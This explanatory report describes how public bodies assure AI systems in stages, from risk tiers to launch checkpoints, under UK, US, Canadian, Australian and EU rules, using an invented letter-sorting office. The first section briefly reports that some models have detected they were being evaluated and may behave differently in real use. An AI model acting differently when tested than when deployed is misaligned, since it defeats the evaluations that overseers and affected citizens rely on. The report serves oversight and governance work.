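# Staged Assurance of AI Systems in Live Public Services

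## What it means to assure an AI system already in use

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort cases, advise citizens, detect fraud and support clinicians. Staged assurance means checking such a system at set points, before launch and for as long as it runs. At each checkpoint, a named person reviews the evidence and decides whether to proceed, fix, pause or stop. A single approval before launch cannot replace these checks, because it covers the system only as it was at that time. Over the years the service runs, claimants raise new issues, Parliament changes the rules, experienced staff leave, and the supplier switches to a newer model.

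The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, warns in its guide *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022) that bias can build up while a system is in use. It gives the example of a police force that arrests younger people and Black people more than others, releases most of them without charge, keeps their photographs and uses these to train its facial recognition software. The software's output then influences where officers go and whom they arrest, and the arrests supply more photographs. A check on launch day could have found the skewed training data but not this feedback loop, which began only when officers acted on the output.

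Testing before launch has limits. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and ran three workshops for NIST, the US standards institute. They point out that pre-launch tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that AI systems often give different outputs for the same input, and that real users interact with a system in more ways than such tests allow for. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. This concern applies to large generative models, the review's main subject. There is little reason to have it about a small classifier that sorts letters, though real letters can still differ from what its testers expected.

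An AI system can go into use with little evidence of how well it works. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's benefits ministry, runs a tool that reads about 25,000 scanned documents a day and lists people who may need urgent help. According to the tool's public record, DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, the developers tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. After the model passed, the team put it into a controlled live setting, checked its output by hand every day and adjusted its thresholds. This order of work was sensible, but two real letters cannot represent 25,000 documents a day, so the department must have learned most of what it knows about the tool's performance after the launch. The public record includes no error rates.

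### Testing, evaluation and assurance

People in this field use "testing", "evaluation" and "assurance" loosely. Boban (2025) distinguishes them in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, which sets out a framework for the Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of testing specialists from UK departments. In this framework, testing generates evidence, evaluation interprets that evidence in context, and assurance gives confidence that the system is safe, fair and accountable. For example, a team might test a model by running a few hundred old letters through it and counting how many of the urgent ones it marks. The team then evaluates the model by deciding whether that count is good enough, given what happens to someone whose urgent letter the model misses.

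The framework uses "testing" and "evaluation" in two conflicting ways. In the first, testing produces evidence and evaluation interprets it. In the second, testing checks the whole system and evaluation checks the model alone. Counting a model's mistakes is therefore testing in the first sense but evaluation in the second. The first sense is more useful because it separates a number from the judgement about it. For example, a team can report 92% accuracy without anyone having asked whether that is enough.

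Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements, based on evidence that others can inspect. The term came from accountancy, according to *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, which defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. The ministry distinguishes trust, which people may give for poor reasons, from justified trust, which rests on reliable evidence. If a department simply takes a supplier's word for a product's accuracy, it has trust but not justified trust. A department that tests thoroughly may well have a trustworthy system, but nobody outside the team has grounds to believe so unless it communicates the results.

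Validation means showing that a system is fit for its intended use in real conditions. Boban contrasts it with verification, which means confirming that the system matches its specification. A letter-sorting model might meet its specification for speed and accuracy but fail validation because the specification left out handwritten letters or because staff ignore its marks. Since real conditions change, a validation result goes out of date, and the public body has to repeat some or all of the work, which is called re-validation, after a change or a set time.

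Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement of a system after deployment, whether continuous or not. They date deployment from the moment a system enters "at least partial working operation". By that definition, a pilot that handles even a few letters from real claimants is already a live service, and the public body owes those claimants the same care as later ones. The reason to monitor is that evaluating AI "isn't about proving it works once", according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), the blog post from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) that presented the testing framework.

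### The model and the service around it

A model is the component that turns an input into an output, such as a letter into a mark. The service is everything between the person who writes and the help that person gets. In the DWP's letter scanner, one step converts scanned pages, including handwriting, into text, and another removes personal data before the model processes the rest. Letters that suggest vulnerability go onto a daily list, which an analytics team assesses before passing cases to the right benefit team. A member of staff can then call up the original scan and decide whether to act. Even if the model never made a mistake, the service could still fail someone because the text-conversion software misread the word "eviction" or because the list sat unread over a weekend, and the model's test scores would not show either failure.

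The procedures around a model can also reduce the harm its mistakes cause. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a second DWP tool, which flags online messages that may indicate a risk of harm to people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It covers about 2 million messages a month. Case managers see flagged messages in red and deal with them first, but they review all the others too, and they can add or remove flags themselves. If the model misses an urgent message, the reply comes later, which may be serious for someone at risk of harm. In an office that read only flagged messages, the same model with the same accuracy would leave every missed message unanswered. Approval therefore has to apply to a particular use of a model in a particular service, and it does not carry over when the software is used elsewhere.

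Staff are also part of the service. Boban warns that people who rely on AI may gradually lose the skills they need to check its output or take over when it fails. The service can therefore get worse even when the model has not changed, and someone who monitors only the model will miss the decline.

### What is particular to public bodies

Benefit claimants cannot go elsewhere if they dislike a chatbot, as a shop's customers can. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, reports that the DWP administered claims for some 24 million people in the year to August 2024, and describes social security as an essential lifeline. A company whose system treats people badly will eventually see them leave. A benefits office that waits for this signal will not get it, and some of the people it fails will be the least able to complain.

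Public decisions also need a basis in law. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, a computer may make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament passed that section long before large language models existed, and it is debatable how much an officer must know or do to be "responsible" for one. The Counsel article suggests that a fully automated process with limited human oversight might not meet this requirement. Claimants are also entitled to a written explanation of any decision that carries a right of appeal, so a system that helps to make such decisions has to record reasons a person can follow.

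Sorting tools fit awkwardly into this scheme. In its record of the letter scanner, the DWP marks the entry on appeals as not applicable because the output does not affect anyone's award. That is reasonable as a description of benefits law, but someone whose urgent letter waits in the ordinary queue is still harmed, has no decision to appeal against, and will probably never learn that a model was involved. Under the government's own wider principle of contestability, as DSIT sets it out, people should be able, where appropriate, to contest a harmful "decision or outcome", and a late reply is an outcome. Until people have a way to contest late replies, an office that uses a sorting tool has to look for the tool's misses itself, because it cannot count on appeals to reveal them.

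The general law offers limited help. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, included public sector automated decision-making in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). It considers judicial review, the court procedure for challenging public decisions, "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated ones, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. New Zealand had no overarching law on how agencies should use automated decision-making when its justice minister ordered a review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

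The law is firmer on equality. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities in Britain to consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. The Court of Appeal clarified what this means for bought-in AI in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), a case about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The judges did not think this check was enough, because people also misidentify faces and because the duty concerns the process an authority follows. One officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias, but he could not compare error rates across everyone who had passed the cameras, because the system deleted the data of nearly everyone who had not triggered an alert.

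The supplier would not release details of its training data, which it regarded as commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not help the police, whose duty was "non-delegable". They also rejected the idea that a trial calls for less checking, and thought that checking matters more, if anything, before or during one. The force broke the law because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The court never found that it was, so missing evidence is a legal problem in itself.

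The same judgment shows how much a supplier controls. The supplier's witness explained that the company typically released a new version of the algorithm every year, so a force that had tested one version thoroughly would have needed to check a year later whether its results still held. The equality duty also continues after launch. Fieldfisher's *AI governance moving up the agenda in public services*, which summarises the EHRC's guidance, stresses that the duty is ongoing and covers AI that an organisation buys or commissions. A public body can address this in the contract. The EHRC recommends a term that obliges the supplier to provide "the information you might need to monitor how the AI is working", as quoted in Burges Salmon's *Artificial intelligence in public services*. A public body that signs without such a term will have less bargaining power afterwards.

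### Where staged checking came from

The closest precursor to staged AI assurance in British government is the digital service assessment. Teams that build online public services present their work at successive phases to assessors, who judge it against a Service Standard that now has 14 points and can send the teams back. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) keeps this process for AI and lists the additional evidence an AI service should provide under each point, from pilot to full operation. On the order of work, it advises, "do not collapse pilot results into live readiness".

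Medicine supplied two other ideas. The first is the phased clinical trial, which exposes more people to a new drug only as evidence about it grows. Researchers give the drug to a small group to look for harm, then to larger groups to study dose and effect, and then compare it with existing treatment in many patients before a regulator licenses it. The second is post-market surveillance, which begins once a product is on sale. Makers of medical devices have to keep collecting reports of faults and injuries, since a harm that affects one user in ten thousand will rarely appear in a trial of a few hundred. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, traces the monitoring of AI after launch to medical device law and to product safety law more widely.

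The medical comparison fails in two ways that matter to a public body. First, a supplier can replace an AI model while the service keeps its name and screens, whereas a licensed pill has the same formula as the pill in the trial. Second, medical device law requires the manufacturer, who knows how the product works, to monitor it in use. After the South Wales judgment, a British authority that buys AI has its own equality duty but lacks the manufacturer's access to the product's inner workings.

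Official frameworks have so far covered testing before launch more fully than monitoring afterwards. Chakraborty compared the four that UK departments most often meet: the US risk management framework, the OECD's principles, the EU's AI Act and the UK government's AI Playbook. They agree closely on what to do before launch but vary in how much they prescribe for live operation. Three of the four give little guidance on going live, when a team should record what normal operation looks like, and all are weak on passing lessons from one department to another. This is one researcher's reading of the documents, and departments may do more than the frameworks set out, as the daily checks on the DWP's letter scanner suggest.

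### An invented example: the letter-sorting office

The calculations from here on use an invented benefits office. It resembles the two DWP tools in purpose, but none of its figures come from them.

The office receives 20,000 letters a month. About 1,000 of them, or 5%, are urgent, meaning that the writer may come to harm if the letter waits its turn. The other 19,000 concern matters such as changes of address and missing forms. A model reads every letter and marks 1,200 as urgent. Staff read those first and then turn to the remaining 18,800, so the model affects only the order in which they read the letters. The office cannot work out from these totals alone how many of the 1,000 urgent letters are among the 1,200.

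## Sorting systems by risk and legal duty

Before the invented letter-sorting office launches its model, it needs to know how much evidence to gather and whose approval to seek. Most governments decide both by assigning each use of AI to a class, often called a risk tier. A search tool for published leaflets might need an afternoon of tests and a team leader's agreement, while a tool that helps to decide claims might need months of testing and a board's approval. Governments define these classes differently, so the same letter sorter can fall into a demanding class in one country and not be regulated as high-risk in another.

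### The UK's four tiers

The Reference Operating Model that CDDO released in May 2026 has four tiers, R1 to R4. Departments may subdivide the tiers but not redefine them. The table gives typical uses for each tier and the controls for two kinds of risk.

| Tier | Typical uses | Fairness | Contestability and redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 low | Searching non-personal content, internal lookups | Awareness of bias | An email route |
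| R2 medium | Drafting assistants, non-binding guidance | A screen for bias | A help channel |
| R3 high | Benefits triage, ranking cases, advice to citizens with real consequences | Tests on sub-groups | A defined appeal |
| R4 critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, statutory functions, vulnerable groups | An external audit | A statutory appeal and an ombudsman |

The nine risk categories are fairness, contestability, financial risk, legal and regulatory compliance, transparency and explainability, accountability and governance, technical robustness, security, and risk to people and the environment. Every tier has a control for every category, and higher tiers require more measurement and more outside involvement. At R1, the team only has to keep bias in mind, while at R3 it must test how the system performs for different groups of people. At R4, an external auditor checks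 fairness and an ombudsman can hear complaints.

The letter sorter belongs in R3 because it determines which cases staff see first, and CDDO names both benefits triage and case prioritisation as R3 uses. An official could argue for R4, since the model is meant to find letters from people who may be at risk of harm, and R4 includes "vulnerable cohorts". R3 fits better as long as staff read every letter and the model affects only the order. If the office stopped reading unmarked letters, the case for R4 would be strong.

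Because of the system's class, the department's assurance board must approve the launch, and the central AI governance board must be told about it. The office must formally test the model on different groups of letter writers, publish an entry in the government's register of algorithmic tools, and define a route of appeal. Since a late reply is not a decision that anyone can appeal against, the office could meet the purpose of that last duty with a telephone line for anyone to say their letter is urgent.

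The model is less clear about how often an R3 system needs fresh approval. Its description of the tiers lists quarterly re-certification under R4 only, but its requirements for live services also include a quarterly record at R3. An R3 office should plan for the stricter reading until CDDO resolves the difference.

Some duties apply at every tier, although the checks are less thorough at low tiers. These duties include naming a senior responsible owner, completing privacy and equality assessments before real users use the service, providing a way to override the system or switch it off, and preparing a monitoring plan with thresholds that the team sets before launch.

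### Putting a number on a risk

A tier covers a whole use of AI, but a team also has to judge the individual risks within it. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) uses the same nine categories. The team scores each risk by rating its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5%, and a 5 means one above 80%. An impact of 1 is negligible and a 5 is catastrophic.

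The risk score depends heavily on how the team words the risk. Suppose the office's model missed 1 urgent letter in every 100, and the team rated the impact of a miss at 4. If the team describes the risk as "the model misses this urgent letter", the probability is 1%, the likelihood rating is 1 and the score is 4 out of 25. If it describes the risk as "the model misses at least one urgent letter this month", and the office receives 1,000 urgent letters that month, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, so the likelihood rating is 5 and the score is 20. Both descriptions are accurate, but the monthly one is more useful for a public service because the office is answerable for everyone who writes to it.

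The toolkit also gives teams a choice in how they rate impact. When a risk has several possible outcomes, a team can either weight them by likelihood or use the worst. If nine late replies in ten caused negligible harm (1) and the tenth caused catastrophic harm (5), the weighted impact would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, against 5 for the worst outcome. The weighted figure suits costs that a department can spread across its budget. It is a poor measure of harm to people, because sparing most claimants does not make up for the harm to one. A team should therefore record the unit and rule it used next to each score, so that others can compare its scores with another team's.

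### High-impact uses in the United States

US federal agencies sort AI into two categories instead of four tiers. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires them to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued it as memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum counts AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to critical government services.

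The test has two parts, the weight of the output in the decision and the seriousness of the effect. A model that supplies one of twenty facts in a file may not count as high-impact even if the decision is grave. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person supervises it, so an agency cannot avoid the classification by pointing to an official who approves every recommendation. The memorandum does not define how much weight makes an output "a principal basis", and officials can reasonably disagree about whether the term covers a model's score that a caseworker reads along with everything else.

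To reduce such disputes, the memorandum lists 15 groups of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI output is a principal basis for their actions. They range from moving robots and performing medical functions in devices to identifying criminal suspects and assessing the risk of foreign nationals seeking entry. For benefits, the list covers the ability to apply, decisions on applications and continued eligibility, fraud detection, and penalties.

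Sorting letters is not clearly on the list, since the model neither takes applications nor decides them. The general definition probably still applies, because the model's mark is the only basis for the reading order and a delay could affect someone's health or safety. Vought's description of AI risk also includes cases in which an application "silently declines to take an action", which fairly describes a model that leaves an urgent letter unmarked.

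An agency that uses high-impact AI has to follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the supplier's code or data can send the system test inputs and study the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers purpose, data, effects, costs and plans for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system reviews it, and the person who accepts the risk signs it.
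3. Monitor performance and adverse effects for as long as the system runs.
4. Train the people who operate the system to interpret its output.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, and take account of it.

Agencies must design the monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system itself, and changes in the context or data. The letter-sorting office could meet all three. Two weeks of letters could arrive in one morning after a postal strike, the supplier could release a new version of the system, or people could write about a new benefit in unfamiliar terms. A dashboard that showed only the model's average accuracy might miss every one of these changes for weeks.

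Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. Small, short pilots can be exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. An official can also decide that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact, but must report this in writing to the chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision and the reasons for it. Outsiders can check these summaries, which matters because agencies did reclassify systems in 2026.

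### Scores in Canada, a threshold in Australia

The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires Canada's federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. The answers about risk produce a score, as a percentage of the maximum, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with slight, brief and reversible effects, and Level IV covers those with very serious and irreversible ones. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Departments publish the results and must update them when a system's functions or scope change.

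A questionnaire should make classes more consistent, because two officials with the same facts ought to reach the same score. A weakness of the Canadian scoring is that it reduces a system's risk score by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards. A system with a raw score of 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. The safeguards may well be good, but the department reports them itself, before the system has handled many real cases.

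Version 2.0 of the Australian federal government's Policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025, with later dates for some duties. Agencies must keep a register of the uses within the policy's scope, name an owner for each and carry out an impact assessment. The scope includes uses that could materially influence administrative decisions. In the assessment, the agency first rates each risk as low, medium or high, without counting extra safeguards. If every rating is low, the agency can stop there. Otherwise it completes the full assessment. An Australian agency therefore cannot avoid the full assessment by promising safeguards, whereas a Canadian department can lower a system's level that way.

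A letter sorter is a borderline case under both schemes, but the better argument is that both apply. An official cannot decide a claim until someone reads the letter, so the reading order is part of how the office handles the case. An office that wanted to avoid the work could argue that neither scheme applies, because the sorter's output contributes to no formal decision about anyone's benefit.

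### What the EU requires of public bodies

The EU's AI Act regulates providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, which use it. Most public bodies are deployers. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits (European Union, 2024).

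Sorting a benefits office's letters by urgency probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. In its guidance on benefits, the European Commission does not count a tool that only indicates which person or body should assess an application as high-risk under the benefits item, because the tool does not evaluate eligibility. A model that looks for urgent letters does not evaluate it either. The Act does treat some kinds of prioritising as high-risk, such as triaging emergency patients and ranking emergency calls, but sorting a benefits office's post is neither. The tool that needs a board's approval in London might therefore have no high-risk duties in Lisbon, although a delayed letter would do the same harm in both cities.

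This reading could change when the European Commission finalises its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it released for consultation in May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them, so a public body would need a good reason to depart from them.

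A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The provider makes this assessment itself, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, which gives regulators a record to examine. A system that is not on the list, as is probably true of the letter sorter, does not need this entry.

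Deployers of high-risk systems have several duties under Article 26 of the Act. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and make sure the input data they control are relevant and representative. They must monitor the system and, if it presents a risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Public authorities must register their use of the system and may not use one that its provider has not registered.

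Article 27 also requires a public body to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment describes who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee the system and what the body will do if the harm occurs. A method the Commission published for EU-funded AI researchers could also help deployers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without using numeric scores or averaging across rights. A serious threat to one right therefore stays visible even if the other rights are safe, whereas the weighted scores in the UK toolkit could hide it.

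None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Legislators cited missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk AI by October 2026, on quality management. The others were still in development, after the bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025.

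A high-risk system already in use when the rules start has to meet them only after a significant change in its design. For systems that public authorities use, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A benefits office that launched an eligibility tool in November 2027 and left the design alone could run it for 32 months after the rules start without meeting them, but an office that launched a new design two months later would have to comply at once. The grace period depends on when the first copy of that type and model reached the EU market, so an office could buy an old design in 2029 and still benefit. Authorities therefore have an incentive to launch early and leave old systems unchanged, although neither makes anyone safer.

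Some parts of the Act do apply in December 2026. Public bodies may not use the kinds of AI it prohibits, and they must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although since the July amendment they need not guarantee a particular level of understanding. Transparency rules began to apply in August, so people should know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The amendment also allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where necessary to detect and correct bias. Authorities in the EU now have a clearer legal basis for comparing error rates between groups, which South Wales Police could not do, but they have no new duty to make the comparison.

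### Where classification goes wrong

All these schemes classify uses of AI, but public bodies buy products. One language model might search published guidance (R1), draft replies for staff to edit (R2) and rank claimants' letters by urgency (R3). The department's register therefore needs a separate line for each use. If it has only one line for the product, all three uses must share a tier. The lowest tier would leave the ranking without proper checks, and the highest would require unnecessary tests of the search tool.

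Uses also change without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose the invented office buys an assistant to draft routine replies and classes it as R2. A few months later, a caseworker with a long queue pastes in a medical report and asks whether the claimant qualifies. The answer is helpful and colleagues copy the idea, so the office is now using the assistant to assess eligibility, which nobody has tested it for. Because the software has not changed since approval, no update notice prompts a review.

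In the EU, this could also change the office's legal position. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. Once the high-risk rules apply, the office would have to produce technical documentation for a model whose design it may know little about.

Monitoring may not catch this kind of change. M-25-21 requires agencies to look for changes in the context of use, but only for systems already classed as high-impact, so an assistant that started in a lower class gets no such check when its use changes. The UK model requires drift alerts at R2, but an alert on the quality of drafted letters would not show that staff had begun to ask about eligibility. A better safeguard is to write down in one sentence what the assistant is for, check a sample of staff requests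 against it every few months, and reclassify the assistant if the sentence is no longer true. This takes a few hours for each tool, and the office would have to tell staff that it reads their requests.

The official who chooses the class may also benefit from a low one. In the UK model, the service or product owner is accountable for the tier. The owner usually wants to launch, and R1 and R2 uses that follow a pre-approved pattern need no special board review. An owner who describes case ranking as "staff productivity" saves months of work. The owner may do so sincerely, because someone who has spent a year on a tool that helps people can believe it is low-risk.

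One argument for leaving the choice with the owner is that they know the service best. CDDO says the most common failure in departments is to deploy nothing, because nobody is sure what is good enough, and it designed the pre-approved routes to address this. It gives no figures for that claim, but delay does do harm, because urgent letters stay unsorted among the rest while the office waits for a board. A second review of every R1 search tool would add to such delays for little benefit.

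A tier that is too low is harder to discover than one that is too high. Owners will complain about a tier that is too high, prompting a review, but they have no reason to complain about one that is too low, and claimants do not know that tiers exist. To catch these errors, a department can have someone with no stake in the launch check a random sample of R1 and R2 classifications, along with every use that ranks people or their cases. It can also follow the American rule of publishing its reasons whenever it decides that a use that looks high-risk is not.

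## The checkpoints from pilot to full service

The invented letter-sorting office knows from its risk tier how much evidence it needs, but it also has to know when to present that evidence and to whom. CDDO's Reference Operating Model divides the life of an AI service into four phases: pilot, managed beta, beta and live. A beta is a version that real users try before the full launch. Each phase has its own question, evidence and list of possible decisions.

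| Phase | Question | Main evidence | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Is this a valid use of AI, and can the team identify the risk? | Reasons for using AI, prototype results, a log of failure types, a first risk register, a comparison with manual or rule-based alternatives | Prepare for managed beta, change direction, stop |
| Managed beta | Can the service work safely with limited users under controlled conditions? | Test results on representative cases, a privacy assessment, an analysis of possible attacks, a rollback plan, accessibility and fairness tests | Proceed to beta, fix, pause |
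| Beta | Can it work safely with real users under controlled conditions? | A performance dashboard, tests of links to outside AI, the log of a rollback rehearsal, incident instructions, a plan to monitor effects on different groups | Prepare for live, fix, pause |
| Live | Can it run safely and continuously at scale, even when the AI degrades, fails or changes? | On-call arrangements, live dashboards, audit logs, update controls, a fallback in case the supplier fails | Go live, go live in part, delay, reassess |

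In the pilot, the team has to show that AI is worth using. The letter office might compare its model with a simple search for words such as "eviction". If the search found nearly as many urgent letters, the office could use that instead, since it is cheaper and every caseworker understands it. CDDO also suggests asking what would cause the team to stop or redesign the project. It is best to ask this early, because a team with a finished prototype can usually find a reason to carry on.

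To leave managed beta, the team needs test results on representative cases with known correct answers. Public bodies often lack such cases. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for online government, has an outside panel that advises on responsible AI. An update on the panel's work (GDS, 2026) describes how hard it is to test language models when a public body has no examples of well-answered queries. The letter office has plenty of old letters, but its files show when staff replied, not whether each letter was urgent. Experienced caseworkers would have to reread several hundred letters and label each one.

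The evidence becomes more practical with each phase. For managed beta, the team needs only a rollback plan, which sets out how to return to the previous version or to manual work. In beta, the team must produce the log of a rollback rehearsal. At the live checkpoint, reviewers ask who can switch the AI off, how the team approves updates, and whether AI is still the most cost-effective way to meet the need.

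CDDO also scores the quality of a team's answers from 1 to 4. An answer of "We have tested this" scores 1. To score 4, the team has to say what the tests showed, which control it put in place, who owns that control and when the team will revise it.

CDDO lists "stop" as a possible decision only for the pilot. At the later checkpoints, reviewers can delay a service or send it back. A department should add the option to stop at every checkpoint, since a team that has spent two years on a system is unlikely to propose abandoning it.

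The operating model is also inconsistent about who decides whether a service goes live. Its description of governance gives the departmental assurance board the decision at each checkpoint and states that the board "approves go-live". Its table of responsibilities makes the senior responsible owner accountable for the go-live decision, with the board only consulted. Perhaps CDDO means that the owner decides and the board can block the launch, but it does not say so. If the owner wanted to launch before Christmas and the board wanted another month of tests, each could claim the final say. The department should settle in advance, and in writing, which of them has it.

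### Whether departments have to follow it

CDDO words the operating model as a set of rules. Every AI service in the UK public sector "must satisfy" seven mandatory commitments, and departments may add commitments but not remove any. Yet CDDO labels the document a "reference release", version 1.0, and lists it on its *AI Technology Enablement* web page, which carries a notice that the page is an alpha version, "not an official GOV.UK page", and subject to change.

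A document with that status cannot bind a department unless the department adopts it as policy, however firmly CDDO words it. The R3 requirements therefore apply in full to the letter office only if its department has adopted the operating model. Without adoption, the office must still meet the requirements that come from the equality duty and data protection law.

The related documents are advisory too. The government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* on GOV.UK as "a starting point" for teams. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* describes the cross-government testing framework as "not a checklist or a rigid standard".

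The older service assessment does bind central government. The official guide *Check if you need to meet the Service Standard* requires departments to have every transactional service assessed, even one that only civil servants use, except for some simple forms. A service is transactional if users can exchange information, money, permission, goods or services through it, or submit personal information that changes a government record. The Department for Education's *Service assessments* places the assessments at the end of the prototype phase (alpha), the private beta and the public beta, and adds that being assessed is a condition of Cabinet Office spending approval.

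It is unclear whether the letter sorter needs an assessment. Claimants exchange information with the office by post, but not through the sorter, and its marks change nothing in the record of their claim. The department could reasonably conclude that the sorter needs no assessment unless its spending approval depends on one. If the letters did count as transactions, the office would handle 240,000 a year, which is above the threshold of 100,000 at which a cross-government panel does the assessment instead of the department's own.

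Evidence gathered for the operating model can still be useful in a service assessment. CDDO's *Service Assessment Questions* includes prompts about AI, such as whether the team is using existing government patterns or building its own solution from scratch. Outside central government, there may be no compulsory checkpoint. Councils can ask other councils for a peer review, but the guide does not require it. GDS's *Guidance for AI adoption* does not cover the whole UK, and the devolved governments decide how it applies in their areas.

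### What testers hand over before launch

The testing framework describes the days around a launch in more detail than the operating model does. For a major change, testing usually ends with a formal report in which the testers recommend going ahead, going ahead with a few conditions, or doing more work on a named problem. The people who govern the service then make the decision, based on the recommendation, the number of defects found and how serious each one is.

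The system should then pass an operational acceptance test, which checks whether the organisation is ready to run it. For ordinary software, this covers matters such as alerts, backup systems and access rights. For AI, the framework adds three capabilities, each with a measure:

- **Override.** Staff can overrule the system, and the team can measure how often they do. In the letter office, a caseworker could mark a letter as urgent or remove the model's mark.
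- **Shutdown.** Staff can stop the system and fall back to manual work, and the team can measure how long this takes on average. The office would time the interval between the instruction to stop and the last letter that the model sorts.
- **Undo.** Staff can reverse what the system has done, and the team can measure how often they do so. The office would need to keep every letter's date of arrival so that it could restore the original order.

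The framework sets no maximum shutdown time or acceptable override rate, so each team has to choose its own. It treats a high override rate as a possible sign of poor performance or lack of trust. A low rate can also be a warning, since it may mean that staff never question the marks. Putting the letters back in order doesn't undo the delay for a claimant whose urgent letter has already gone unread for a week.

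After release, the team runs a short test of the whole process in the live environment and completes a deployment checklist. This includes confirming, for example, that the team has archived the exact version of the model, switched on the monitoring alerts, obtained security approval and published the transparency record. The last document is the approval record, which may be a signed form or the minutes of a meeting. A form is safer, because minutes with wording such as "the board noted the report" may leave nobody accountable for the launch.

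### The American exemption for pilots

US federal agencies do not have to take high-impact AI through a series of phases. Vought's memorandum M-25-21 sets one list of minimum practices for all such uses, and it exempts pilots from the list on four conditions:

1. The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
2. The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
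3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

This design is simple and lets an agency try an idea without first completing a full impact assessment. But it has one large step where the UK operating model has several small ones. An American pilot may meet few of the practices until the day it becomes a regular service, when it must meet them all. Vought also gives no figure for "limited" scale or duration. An agency that serves tens of millions of people might sincerely regard a year-long, 50,000-person pilot as small.

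Opting out is difficult when the people affected do not operate the system. Someone who posts a letter to a benefits office does not know that a model will read it. The office could print a notice and an opt-out box on its forms, though people in a crisis are unlikely to read the notice closely.

A British authority could not use a similar exemption to avoid checking for bias. The South Wales Police case showed that the equality duty applies to trials too. CDDO requires privacy and equality assessments, with no exception for pilots.

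### How a pilot becomes a service

Pilots are official policy in Britain. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reviews a portfolio of projects in which departments were to experiment, pilot new uses and learn quickly. This "test-and-learn" approach works only if each pilot ends in a decision, but a pilot can easily continue without one.

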